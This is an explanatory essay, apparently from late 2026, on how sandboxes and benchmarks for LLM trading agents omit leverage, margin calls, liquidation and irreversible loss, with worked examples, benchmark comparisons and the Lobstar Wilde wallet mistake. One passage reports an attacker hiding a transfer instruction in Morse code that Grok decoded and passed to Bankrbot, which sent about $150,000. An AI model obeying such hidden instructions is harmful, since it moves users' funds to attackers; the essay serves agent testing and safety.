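# Testing AI financial agents in sandboxes that leave out leverage and ruin

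## How a trading agent is tested, and how borrowing changes the result

An AI financial agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decides what to buy or sell and sends the orders itself. The American online broker Robinhood began letting retail customers connect their own agents to a dedicated trading account in May 2026, and more than 150,000 had opened one by the end of September (Robinhood, 2026).

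Before handing an agent money, a careful developer runs it in a sandbox, a test environment in which the agent's financial actions have no effect outside the test. Someone then uses the results to reach a safety verdict, a judgment of whether the agent is safe to run in a stated deployment. The simplest sandbox is a pretend account in which the agent starts with some cash and buys things with it, and the account's value rises and falls with their prices. Real brokers and exchanges also lend money, demand more money from the customer when a trade goes badly, and sell the customer's holdings without asking. An agent that looks careful in the pretend account can therefore lose everything in a real one.

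### One decision, from prices to order

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a contest in which the company gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. On the morning of 19 October 2025, Nof1's software sent one of the models, Anthropic's Claude, a long block of text containing the current bitcoin price ($107,982.50), recent prices at three-minute intervals, some standard chart indicators, and the same data for five other coins. The text also listed what was in Claude's account, which was worth $10,258.87 in total, with $8,308.94 in cash and one open bet on a coin named XRP.

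Claude wrote out its reasoning as it went through the coins, checked that the XRP bet still fitted its earlier plan, and settled on bitcoin. Its answer ended with an order, in a fixed format, to buy 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, sell if the price fell to $106,361, and take the profit at $111,000. Ordinary software passed the order to the exchange. Two or three minutes later the cycle started again with new numbers, and Claude chose to hold. It made the same choice 443 times in a row, until bitcoin reached $111,000 and the position closed automatically, 15 hours and 44 minutes after it opened.

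Nof1's models received no news and could not look anything up. In other designs, the agent gathers information by calling tools, which are functions that the surrounding software gives the model. Robinhood's customer help page, *Trading with your agent*, lists separate tools for retrieving the portfolio, retrieving stock prices, simulating an order to check for warnings, and placing the order. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) started a new round every four hours and required agents to search for news at least once before finishing each round.

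Only the order affects the account, so the order's format limits what a test can reveal. Nof1's format has a field for leverage. The version of Robinhood's tools on that help page accepts only purchases of stock and sales of stock already owned, so a test that uses it can't show how much leverage the agent would have requested in Nof1's format. Other software may not catch a reckless order either. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents. Seven had released code, and none of the seven enforced a limit on position size in code outside the language model.

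### Backtest, paper trading and a small live account

Testers usually run an agent in one of three ways.

A backtest runs a trading agent over recorded past prices. Every agent faces the same history, and the tester can repeat the run a hundred times or change one setting and try again. However, the software has to assume how each order would have gone through, and the language model may already have read about the period during its training.

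Paper trading uses pretend money at live prices, so no order can lose anyone real money. Future prices can't leak to the agent because nobody knows them yet. But as *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) points out, each trading day happens only once. The tester cannot rerun a test, and can compare two agents only if both traded on the same days.

A small live account is not a sandbox, because its orders go to real buyers and sellers, with real fees and delays. The tester controls only the amount at stake, and sets it at a sum they can afford to lose. Nof1 tested this way because paper trading cannot reproduce how hard it is to get orders filled against other traders.

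Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, put the same trading methods through all three tests with their settings frozen. They ran 14 methods in a backtest and in paper trading over the same dates, 4 June to 21 September 2026. The two returns differed by 6.25 percentage points on average. A trader built on the Qwen language model gained 11.35% in the backtest and 37.77% in paper trading. Ten of the 14 methods did better in paper trading than in the backtest, so applying a standard discount to backtest returns would not correct them.

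Four of the methods then traded real money for four weeks. Three earned less than they did in paper trading over the same days, and the Qwen trader's gain fell from 10.10% to 3.72%. The gap between the price a method intended to get and the price it got grew from about 0.3 to 1.9 parts per thousand. On average, the paper results were closer to the live results than the backtests were, as one would expect, though four methods over four weeks is limited evidence.

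The steps on this ladder differ in where the prices come from and whether the money is real. The tester chooses the account's rules separately, so moving up the ladder does not make a test realistic in every respect. A backtest can simulate borrowing and forced sales in full detail, while a live account that holds only cash will never involve either. Published work often leaves such rules unclear. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested agents on the results of their own trades, and only 47 reported how the simulated orders were supposed to execute.

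### Leverage, margin and liquidation

Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it. Claude's 0.62 bitcoin cost about $67,000, with roughly $3,350 of the account's money behind it, so the leverage was 20. When bitcoin rose 2.75%, the trade made about $1,840 before fees, or 55% of the money behind it. Leverage multiplies losses by the same factor, so lenders and exchanges protect themselves with margin.

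Initial margin is the trader's own money needed to open a position. Maintenance margin is the lower amount needed to keep it open. When losses push an account below its required margin, the broker may issue a margin call, a demand to add money. If the trader does not add the money, or if the exchange does not issue margin calls, the broker or exchange liquidates the position, meaning it closes the position by force at whatever price the market offers. In Nof1's account data, the liquidation price of Claude's bitcoin position was $103,972, less than 4% below the price Claude paid. Claude's exit order at $106,361 would have closed the position before liquidation as long as the market did not jump past it.

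Claude was trading a perpetual future, a leveraged contract that tracks an asset's price and has no expiry date. Holders on one side make periodic funding payments to holders on the other, which keeps the contract's price near the asset's. An agent can use a perpetual future to bet on a fall in price as easily as on a rise.

A drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far, and an account can recover from one. Ruin is a loss after which the account cannot continue, whatever prices do next. Common performance scores can fail to reflect even an enormous drawdown. In Yu and colleagues' backtest for 2025, a leveraged trader built on the DeepSeek language model lost 43% over the year and at its worst stood 96.85% below its peak. It also had the highest alpha of all 32 methods, alpha being the return beyond what a method's exposure to the market would explain.

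### A fall of 12% and a recovery

Suppose an asset's price falls 12%, from $100 to $88, and then climbs to $105. Two traders each start with $1,000, buy at $100, and intend to hold.

The cash trader buys 10 units. They are worth $880 at the low and $1,050 at the end, a gain of 5%.

The other trader uses 10 times leverage and controls 100 units worth $10,000, of which $9,000 is in effect borrowed. Each $1 fall in the price loses the trader $100. If the maintenance margin is 1% of the position's value, the exchange liquidates the position when the price reaches about $90.91. The position is then worth $9,091, and the trader's own share has shrunk to $91, or 1% of that value. At best the trader keeps the $91, less fees. The price falls further to $88 and then rises to $105, but the trader no longer holds the units and gains nothing from the recovery.

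Now change only the depth of the dip.

| Price path | Cash account | 10 times leverage | 10 times leverage in a simulator without liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, then $105 | +5% | +50% | +50% |
| $100, $92, $105 | +5% | +50% | +50% |
| $100, $88, $105 | +5% | −91% | +50% |

The cash trader's result depends only on the first and last prices. The leveraged trader's result also depends on the lowest price along the way. If the price ends at $105, the leveraged trader gains 50% after a dip of 8% but loses nearly everything after a dip of 12%.

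With a margin call, the leveraged trader would have had to decide whether to add money to a losing trade. Staying above the required margin as the price fell to $88 would have taken another $288. A trader who had that money and added it would have finished with $1,788 on $1,288 paid in, a gain of 39%. Had the price kept falling, the $288 would have been lost too. Survival therefore depends partly on money outside the account and on how the agent responds to a margin call, and a test without margin calls provides no evidence about either.

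The last column of the table is the most misleading. Its simulator multiplies gains and losses by ten but never liquidates the account. It keeps the position open at the low, when the account is worth minus $200, and then reports a 50% profit on a trade that no exchange would have let the trader finish.

### Two agents with the same score

Two agents tested on this price path in a cash-only sandbox both buy and hold, and both finish up 5% with a 12% drawdown, so a tester has no grounds for preferring either. When they are deployed in an account that offers leverage, one doesn't use it and earns 5% again, while the other takes 10 times leverage and is left with $91. The agents already differed in this way during the test, but the sandbox couldn't show it because neither could borrow. A sandbox that offers leverage but omits liquidation is even more misleading, because it ranks the leveraged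 agent higher.

A deployer can forbid borrowing. If the live account holds only cash, a cash-only sandbox matches it in this respect and the verdict stands. But accounts change after the test. Robinhood (2026) said in its launch announcement that agents could trade only stocks for the time being, with options, crypto and futures to come. The Information reported that options arrived soon afterwards. In September the broker announced perpetual futures for its American customers. 卜 reports in *睡着觉也能炒股？*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that these offer leverage of up to 10 times on bitcoin and ether. It is unclear whether agents will get access to those contracts. If they do, every verdict from a cash-only test will lapse that day, even though the agent has not changed.

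In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) found that only 3.2% of the positions in one fleet of leveraged agents ended in liquidation, but those positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. This was the case even though most of the fleet's trading was simulated and the simulator liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have.

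Four omissions can make a sandbox go wrong in this way. Without margin calls, the agent never has to choose between adding money and giving up its position. Without liquidation, it can hold every losing position and wait for a recovery. The third omission is counterparty default, in which a broker, exchange or trading partner fails to pay what it owes. This can hurt an agent that never borrowed and was right about the price. The fourth is irreversible loss. Test software can restore the starting balance before the next run, so ruin becomes one bad score averaged with the others. The leveraged trader in the example has $91 and would need to multiply it elevenfold to get back to the starting balance.

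## Stating what the test must show and which losses cannot be undone

Readers can tell which accounts a safety verdict covers only if the tester wrote down, before building the sandbox, what the test was supposed to show.

### Writing the claim first

No test result can refute the claim that "the agent trades safely". If the agent loses 40% in a simulated year, one person may call it unsafe and another may blame a bad year for shares, and neither has misread the result. A testable claim would be "in a cash account of $10,000, the chance of losing over half within a year is below 1%". A 40% loss is compatible with this claim, but a 60% loss is evidence against it, and five such losses in a hundred runs would be enough to reject it.

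A complete claim specifies the account, the agent's permissions, the horizon, the size of the loss and its probability. The example leaves out the permissions. Finance Magnates, in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, sorted the products that retail brokers had launched by June 2026 into three tiers: agents that can only read the account, agents that can draft orders for the customer to approve, and agents that can trade by themselves. A test of an agent acting alone does not cover the same agent with a person approving its orders, because that person may catch its mistakes or may approve every order without reading it.

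"Losing over half within a year" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the account's value on the last day or to its lowest value on any day. Write V₀ for the starting value and Vₜ for the value after t days, leaving out money the owner adds or withdraws. The two readings are:

- P(V₃₆₅ < 0.5 × V₀) < 0.01
- P(lowest Vₜ during the year < 0.5 × V₀) < 0.01

Suppose an account drops to $4,000 in March and ends the year at $9,000. If the test sets a minimum balance between those amounts, the account fails only if the minimum applies throughout the year, not just at the end. It should apply throughout the year where a broker can liquidate positions, since the broker may do so before the account recovers.

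An agent's chance of losing half the account depends on the market conditions the tester assumes. It may be 1% in calm years and far higher in a year with a crash, so the claim has to name the historical periods or simulated conditions behind the figure. A year of paper trading yields one observation, which can't distinguish a 1% annual chance from a 10% one.

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026), which covers agents that sign cryptocurrency transactions, rules out a guarantee that the agent will do what its user meant. A claim about losses avoids this problem because a tester can check a balance without settling what anyone meant.

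### Losses that end a run or cannot be reversed

An agent whose shares fall 20% can still recover by trading, but some losses make recovery impossible. A sandbox that restores the starting balance misrepresents all such losses.

When the balance reaches zero, the agent can't place another order, but in the sandbox the next run starts with $10,000 again. Suppose an agent gains 12% in each of nine runs and loses everything in the tenth. The average result is a gain of 0.8%, which looks harmless. An owner who went through the same ten periods with one account would have nothing left, no matter when the total loss came.

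An agent that borrows can lose more than its owner deposited. Suppose the agent has $10,000, borrows another $10,000 and puts it all into one stock, which falls 60% overnight. The shares are now worth $8,000, so the owner still owes $2,000 after selling them. In *Can I increase my available investable margin?*, Robinhood tells customers that they must repay a margin loan whatever the securities are worth. A simulator that doesn't let the account balance fall below zero records a loss of 100% instead of 120%, and a reset cancels a debt that a real broker would collect.

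Forced closure at a bad price turns a temporary fall into a permanent loss, as it did for the leveraged trader who missed the recovery to $105. It can also happen when the price has not moved. Robinhood reserves the right to raise its maintenance margin without notice and to sell a customer's holdings without prior approval. Before the fall, the owner of the same $20,000 position has $10,000 of their own money in it. If the broker raises the requirement from 30% to 60% of the position's value, the owner needs $12,000 and must add $2,000, or the broker can sell about $3,300 of stock at whatever price it gets. In a resettable sandbox, the forced sale looks like any other losing trade, and the next run gives the agent fresh money to buy back in.

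An agent may send money to the wrong place without making a trading mistake. Blockchain transfers are final by design. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022) proposed new Ethereum token standards that would let an affected party ask for a transfer to be frozen and reversed within a set period, such as four days, but ordinary tokens have no such period. Resetting the sandbox restores the money, and the log contains one wrong call among hundreds of correct ones.

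An agent that mistakes a successful payment for a failed one may well pay twice. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* draws its list of failures from 108 live operations by a deployed wallet system. In one type of failure, the network connection confirms a transaction and then retracts the confirmation seconds later, so the agent reports a failure although the payment went through. A simulated payment tool that always returns the true outcome never exposes the agent to this situation.

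### The tip that emptied a wallet

*What happens to your money* (2026), by the financial comparison site Finder, reports that on 22 February an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about a quarter of a million dollars instead of the intended small tip. Finder attributes that figure to the bot. The agent's operator, the programmer Nik Pash, published his own account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash.

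Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 worth of the cryptocurrency Solana. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, which summarises Pash's technical explanation, the agent's session then crashed because a tool's name exceeded a character limit. The crash prevented the software from saving the agent's recent memory.

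After the restart, the agent still had its personality files, its long-term notes and the ability to tip people, but no memory of already owning 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for 4 Solana, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token and only then checked its balance. It mistook the 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought and sent them all.

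How much the agent lost depends on how one values the tokens. Pash put them at roughly $450,000, and SolanaFloor at about $441,000 when the agent sent them. But SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for a sale that large. A sandbox that multiplies the number of tokens by the latest price would overstate what the agent could have raised by selling them, perhaps tenfold.

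Nobody could reverse the transfer, and once the recipient had sold, even a willing one could have returned only the proceeds. SolanaFloor reports that trading fees from the publicity refilled the wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. But those fees were new income, and most agents that give away their holdings won't get similar publicity. The agent's loss was irreversible but didn't ruin it, so a test needs to record irreversible loss and ruin separately.

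The error could happen only because the wallet kept its state after the agent lost its memory. A sandbox that resets both at the start of every run could not have produced it. To test for this kind of failure, a tester has to crash the agent partway through a run and restart it with the same wallet.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a check on the amount or the recipient could have flagged the payment even if no one knew why the agent made it. Such a check would also cover deliberate theft. In another case the paper describes, an attacker hid a transfer instruction in Morse code and had the chatbot Grok decode it and pass it to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.

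### How much of a loss can be recovered

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work in the Federal Reserve System, adapt a formula that banks use to estimate expected loan losses in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults, the share of the loan it would then lose, and the amount lent. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach.

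Recoverability, the share of a loss that someone can get back after the action, fits into the same formula. If r is that share, then:

expected unrecovered loss = probability × severity × exposure × (1 − r)

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of taking an action that loses 60% of a $10,000 account. The expected unrecovered loss is $60 a year if the owner can recover nothing, and $6 if the owner can recover 90%. A sandbox that restores the balance in effect sets r, the fraction recovered, to 1 for every action, so the expected unrecovered loss is zero however reckless the agent is.

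The value of r also changes with time. An agent can cancel an order to buy stock at no cost until it executes. After that, it can only sell the shares at the market price. In the Lobstar Wilde case, once the transfer went through, any recovery depended on the recipient's goodwill. A tester can therefore record how much of each type of action is recoverable and for how long, and count only the unrecoverable remainder as a loss.

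The $60 average cannot replace a limit on the probability of a large loss, because the owner loses $6,000 in one year out of 100 and nothing in the other 99. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when harm is irreversible, no amount of detection or later repair can satisfy a limit on such extreme losses, so only prevention works. Their proof assumes that a reviewer cannot intercept the irreversible action. An approval step that holds a transfer until a person has read it breaks that assumption, and in practice it is a form of prevention. They describe all their numerical parameters as illustrative and leave calibration to real deployments as an open problem, so a tester can use the structure but cannot take a threshold from the paper.

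### What retail accounts let an agent do in late 2026

Robinhood's customers can connect an outside agent or use Robinhood Agents, the in-app version the company announced in September. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, both kinds trade only from a dedicated account that the customer funds separately, but an outside agent can read the balances and order history of all the customer's accounts.

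Robinhood states on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, that in-app agents ask for approval of each trade by default. Customers can switch this off at any time, according to Robinhood's announcement. Finder reports that Robinhood is still rolling out approvals for outside agents and that some customers do not have them yet.

Agents could trade only stocks at launch, but Finder, citing Robinhood's documentation, now lists stocks, options and crypto. Agents cannot trade futures or combine several options in one order. They also cannot transfer crypto, so an agent could not repeat Lobstar Wilde's mistake from this account. Robinhood (2026) separately offers a virtual payment card for agents, on which customers can set a monthly limit.

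It is harder to establish whether an agent can borrow. Robinhood does not mention margin in its overview of agentic accounts. But in the *AI Agent Agreement* it wrote for employees testing an unreleased version of the in-app agent, it warns that anyone who opens the agentic account as a margin account could lose more than their initial investment. Those terms never applied to customers, so they show only that Robinhood had considered margin accounts for agents.

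Options can also lead to borrowing. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, and using that right is called exercising the option. In *What's margin investing?*, Robinhood warns that exercising an option may require margin even when the customer has disabled margin investing. If the agent holds one option to buy 100 shares at $150, exercising it costs $15,000, which is $5,000 more than a $10,000 account contains. A tester who has been told that margin is off should still find out what happens to options on the day they expire.

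None of the controls that Robinhood describes caps the total loss. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time, as Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, but a $500 limit still lets an agent commit $10,000 in 20 orders. Under the employee-testing terms, automated tasks could run every minute, so 20 orders would take about 20 minutes. Switching the agent off stops new orders, but under the same terms it does not cancel those already submitted. Without borrowing, only the money in the dedicated account limits the total loss.

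The customer bears the cost of errors. Robinhood makes customers assume all risk for trades their agents execute. According to Finder, Webull provides its tools "as is" and makes customers responsible for checking every order, and Public and SoFi have similar terms. SIPC, which protects US brokerage customers, covers up to $500,000 per customer in assets that go missing when a broker fails. Finder points out that it does not cover a trade the customer never intended. It is uncertain how far the brokers' terms would hold up in a dispute, and Roberts describes the legal liability as unclear.

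For one of these Robinhood accounts, the claim from the start of this section could read: "In an agentic account opened with $10,000, with margin investing disabled, single options allowed and approvals switched off, the chance that the account falls below $5,000 at any time within a year, or ends up owing money, is below 1%." A customer who moves the same agent to Webull, where Finder reports that agents can already trade futures, needs a new claim and a new test.

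## What current trading benchmarks model and leave out

A developer testing a claim like this one will probably look first at the published benchmarks for trading agents, which supply prices, rules and other agents' scores. The table below compares seven from 2025 and 2026. None of the seven papers describes a margin call or a liquidation, so a good score on any of these benchmarks doesn't measure how an agent handles either.

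### Seven benchmarks compared

The most common design gives the agent a pretend cash account and recent prices. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had language models trade shares in 20 large American companies once a day. *AI-TRADER* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covered American and Chinese stocks as well as cryptocurrencies, and its agents had to find their own news. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) added Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as an interest-rate rise. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, a benchmark where agents can bet against an asset as well as for it.

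The other three benchmarks are more specialised. *TRADERBENCH* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) alters recorded crypto prices to test whether misleading data disrupts agents' trading. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) introduces TradeArena, which logs both what an agent requested and what a separate risk check allowed. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays recorded orders from Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on the outcomes of events.

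In the table, "not stated" means the paper does not settle the point. Slippage is the gap between the price an agent expects and the price it gets.

| Benchmark | Assets | Length | Short selling | Borrowing | Margin calls | Liquidation | Trading costs | At zero balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | 20 Dow Jones stocks | 82 trading days | Not stated | No; orders must fit the available money | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
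| LiveTradeBench | 15 US stocks; 10 Polymarket markets | 50 trading days | No, but agents can buy "no" contracts | No; allocations add up to 100% | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| AI-Trader | Nasdaq-100 and SSE-50 stocks; 10 cryptocurrencies | About five weeks for stocks, two for crypto | Not stated | No; orders must fit the available money | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
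| Agent Market Arena | Two stocks, bitcoin, ether | Two months | Yes, at a fixed size | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None in the return formula; the dashboard shows returns with and without fees | Not stated |
| TraderBench | Cryptocurrencies; questions about options | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Slippage | Not stated |
| TradeArena | S&P 500, bitcoin, ether; 51 US stocks; invented assets | 52 weekly or 40 hourly decisions in the main language-model runs | Not stated | Not stated; a risk check cuts oversized positions | Not stated | Not stated | Commissions and slippage | Not stated |
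| PredictionMarketBench | Kalshi event contracts | Four events of 37 to 67 hours | Agents can buy "no" contracts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Fees | Not stated; each event starts with a new $1,000 |

Most of these tests are short, partly because several designers use only recent or live prices, which a model cannot have read about in training. This guards against look-ahead bias, the use of information that was not available at the simulated date. InvestorBench, an earlier benchmark, replayed prices from 2021 and before for one stock at a time, and Chen and colleagues object that newer models may have memorized them. But a test limited to the last few months will rarely include a crash, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their four-month test may miss rare but important market events.

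Trading costs get less attention in most of these papers than their effect warrants. Xue ran a rule-based agent on the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether from May 2021 to May 2026. The agent gained 96.5% with idealised execution. When the simulator included commissions, slippage, delays and limits on order size, the agent gained 13.6% and had 62 orders rejected.

### A trading day in StockBench

Suppose that one morning an agent in StockBench has an account worth $100,000, of which $70,000 is in shares and $30,000 in cash.

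The agent first receives the opening prices of all 20 stocks, its own holdings and recent actions, and up to five news articles per stock from the previous 48 hours. It picks a few stocks for closer study, and the software supplies figures such as each company's market value, dividends and price-to-earnings ratio. The agent then decides whether to increase, decrease or hold its position in each stock. For example, it might decide to add $20,000 to each of two stocks.

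The software converts the dollar amounts into shares at the opening price and calculates that the orders cost $40,000. The account has only $30,000 in cash, so the software reports the shortfall and makes the agent revise its orders until the cash covers them. The agent changes the orders to $15,000 of each stock, the software records the new portfolio, and the simulation moves to the next day.

A broker offering margin could have lent the missing $10,000. The agent would then have held $110,000 of stock on $100,000 of its own money, a leverage of 1.1. StockBench treats the same request as a mistake to correct, and it may well be one, since Chen and colleagues list arithmetic errors among the agents' common failures. A tester who reuses the benchmark could easily log every rejected order and the agent's reasons for it, but the log would not reveal much about borrowing, because an agent that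 knows it has only cash has no reason to work out how much it would borrow.

The agent in StockBench also can't leave an instruction to sell if a price falls during the day, because it trades only once a day, at the open. It can't add money to the account and is never required to. Its account can reach zero only if every share it owns becomes worthless, which is very unlikely for 20 of America's largest companies within four months.

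Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agents can manage downside risk effectively. Their comparison portfolio split the money equally among the 20 stocks and never traded, and its drawdown was 15.2%. All 13 models in the results had smaller drawdowns, from 11.2% to 14.9%. But the comparison portfolio was fully invested from the first day, while the agents started in cash and could keep some. Holding a tenth of the money in cash would alone have reduced the portfolio's drawdown to about 13.7%, close to the median model's 13.9%. In a separate test over the falling market of January to April 2025, every agent had a lower return than the comparison portfolio.

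A trader who bought the comparison portfolio at its peak with seven times leverage would have lost everything. The models' drawdowns don't show which of them, if any, would have borrowed that much.

### Short selling without a margin account

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. If the price rises, the loss has no upper limit, so brokers require margin for short positions too. Agent Market Arena allows short positions but does not describe a margin account.

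Each day, an agent in this benchmark chooses to buy (+1), sell (−1) or hold (0), and the software calculates:

daily return = signal × percentage change in price

The benchmark then compounds the daily returns. Suppose an agent with $1,000 sells ten shares short at $100, and the price rises 20% a day for four days, to $207.36. A real short seller who held that position would have $2,000, including the proceeds of the sale, but would need $2,073.60 to buy the shares back. The account would be $73.60 below zero, and a broker would have liquidated it well before then. Under the benchmark's formula, the agent loses 20% of its remaining money each day and still has $410 after four days.

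The two results differ because the formula in effect buys back part of the losing position every day, so the position never exceeds the shrinking account. A real agent would have to place those orders itself. The formula also has no rule for an account that falls below zero. If the price of a shorted asset rose 150% in one day, the formula would put the account at minus 50% of its starting value. A second such day would multiply two negative numbers and bring the account back to plus 25%. Neither Tesla nor bitcoin is likely to rise that much in a day, but a developer who copies the formula for smaller coins should add a rule that ends the run when the account is wiped out.

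The benchmark defines "hold" inconsistently, which could also mislead anyone who reuses it. Qian and colleagues describe it in the main text as keeping the current position, but their prompt defines it as having no position. The formula uses the prompt's definition and sets the return to zero. An agent that understood "hold" in the ordinary sense would believe it still had a position, but the benchmark would no longer count that position's gains or losses.

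### Large losses without leverage

Some accounts remain risky even when leverage is forbidden. In LiveTradeBench, an agent divides its money among the available assets and cash. No allocation can be negative and the allocations must add up to 100%, which rules out borrowing and short selling. The same 21 models traded under these rules in two markets, with very different results.

On American stocks, no model had a drawdown above 3.54%. A version of Qwen3 with extended reasoning had a drawdown of 2.32% on stocks but 72.1% on Polymarket, where a contract becomes worthless if the event it names doesn't happen. After the Polymarket drawdown, it would have needed a gain of 258% to return to its peak. GPT-4.1, which earned the most on stocks, lost about a third of its money on Polymarket. The stock results alone would have given a tester no warning of either loss, so a safety verdict has to specify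 the assets it covers as well as the leverage.

Agents in PredictionMarketBench also trade contracts that can expire worthless, but their starting balance is restored for each event, so losses don't compound. Arora and Malpani gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a new $1,000 for each of four events. It lost 6.48% on a bitcoin contract, gained 0.75% on New York's temperature, and lost 3.41% and 1.93% on two football events. They report a total return of −2.77%, which is the net loss divided by the $4,000 in starting money. A single account with the same percentage results across all four events would have lost 10.7%.

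At its lowest point during the bitcoin event, the model's account was 36% below its earlier peak, a drop that neither number reflects. The prompt had told the model to be conservative and to keep any one position below 20% of the account. The test therefore partly measures whether a model follows instructions about bet size, and the result may not carry over to an agent without such instructions.

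### Looking robust by doing nothing

An agent that trades well on clean data may still fail when other traders plant false signals. TraderBench tests for this by running agents on four versions of recorded cryptocurrency prices:

- The first is the unaltered history.
- The noisy version adds random price errors of about 2% and occasional bursts of trading volume at three times the normal level.
- The "meta" version combines noise with altered trends and false breakouts, in which a price seems to leave its usual range and then returns.
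- The adversarial version inserts false signals aimed at common trading rules, such as one moving average crossing another.

For each version, the agent's score combines its total return (35%), Sharpe ratio (30%), share of winning trades (20%) and maximum drawdown (15%). The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns. Unaltered prices count for 40% of the combined score, the noisy version for 30%, the adversarial version for 20% and the meta version for 10%.

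Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34.3 out of 100 on every version, and none of the seven varied by as much as two points. The abstract gives eight of 13, which fits the results if one also counts a variant of Qwen3 with extended thinking. Even signals designed to fool these models barely changed their scores. Yuan and colleagues think the models followed a fixed strategy, probably trading very little or buying and holding, and describe the result as robustness through inaction.

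This explanation is plausible, but Yuan and colleagues do not report how often each model traded. It also covers both inactive agents that never buy, which lose nothing in a crash, and those that buy on the first day and then hold, which suffer the whole fall. Fan and colleagues did count trades in AI-Trader. During a two-week fall in crypto prices, GPT-5 made no trade in 78% of its decision periods and still lost 16.41% because it held coins the whole time.

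Among the more active models in TraderBench, Google's Gemma 3 had the highest overall crypto score but also the largest drop, from 62.7 on clean prices to 34.2 on noisy ones. Yuan and colleagues ran each model only once, on six crypto tasks, so chance may explain part of that drop. Still, false prices can mislead an agent only if it responds to prices, so a robustness score means little for one that doesn't.

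A tester can easily check whether a score reflects resistance to manipulation by running two simple programs through the same altered prices, one that never trades and one that buys once and holds, and publishing their scores next to the agents'. If an agent's score matches either program's, the test has not shown that the agent can withstand manipulation. The tester should also record the agent's position at every step, because an agent may pass by staying in cash and then start trading once its owner changes the prompt.

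TraderBench comes closest to leverage in its separate section on options, which let a trader profit from the price moves of many shares for a small outlay. The models scored 80 to 93 out of 100 on calculating an option position's possible profit and loss, but only 18 to 53 on calculating how the option's value responds to changes in the share price, time and volatility. An agent that gets those sensitivities wrong can wrongly treat one position as offsetting another. However, the section only tests answers to questions, so a mistake lowers the agent's score but can't empty an account.

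### Why designers leave leverage out

Designers have good reasons to keep agents from borrowing. Qian and colleagues standardise what agents see and do so that differences in performance come from reasoning ability, not implementation. Fan and colleagues limit agents to buying, selling and holding to keep the set of actions from becoming too complex and to make decisions easy to interpret. Fixing the size of bets also separates skill at forecasting from willingness to gamble, which seems to me the strongest reason, though none of the papers spells it out.

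Suppose an asset moves up or down by 1% every day. One agent predicts the direction correctly on 55% of days and never borrows, so it earns 0.10% a day on average. Another is right on only 52% of days but uses three times leverage, so it earns 0.12%. A ranking by return puts the worse forecaster first. If both agents have to bet the same amount, the better forecaster earns 0.10% against 0.04% and ranks first. Ranking by Sharpe ratio solves part of the problem, since tripling every bet triples both the average return and its variability, so the ratio stays the same. But this works only if the agent keeps its leverage constant, borrows cheaply and is never liquidated.

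A test without leverage is a sound way to rank forecasting skill if the agents trade the same assets on the same days and the tester repeats the runs often enough. Doing enough runs is hard. In StockBench, the Kimi-K2 model gained 1.9% on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, while most of the leading models were less than one point apart. The software around the model can also hide differences in skill. On each of the four assets in Agent Market Arena, one of the four agent designs produced the same return with all five language models, so it could not be used to rank them.

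A safety verdict is another matter, because the size of the bets can affect the chance of ruin far more than skill does. Give the better forecaster $1,000 and let it keep a position of constant dollar size. If p is the chance of a winning day and n is the number of losing days, net of winning ones, that would empty the account, then:

chance of eventual ruin = ((1 − p) / p)ⁿ

With a $1,000 position, the better forecaster wins or loses $10 a day, so n is 100 and its chance of ruin is about two in a billion. A $20,000 position raises the daily win or loss to $200, which lowers n to 5 and raises the chance of ruin to 37%. The worse forecaster, which is right on 52% of days and holds a $1,000 position, has a 0.03% chance of ruin. The agent that ranks higher on skill is thus about a thousand times more likely to be ruined if it uses 20 times leverage and its rival doesn't borrow. The formula ignores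 fees and liquidation, which would both increase the leveraged agent's risk.

Multiplying the gains and losses from an agent's recorded trades gives a rough idea of what a given level of leverage would have done to those trades. It cannot show how much leverage the agent would have chosen, or whether it would have traded differently after losing half its money.

### What models request when they set their own weights

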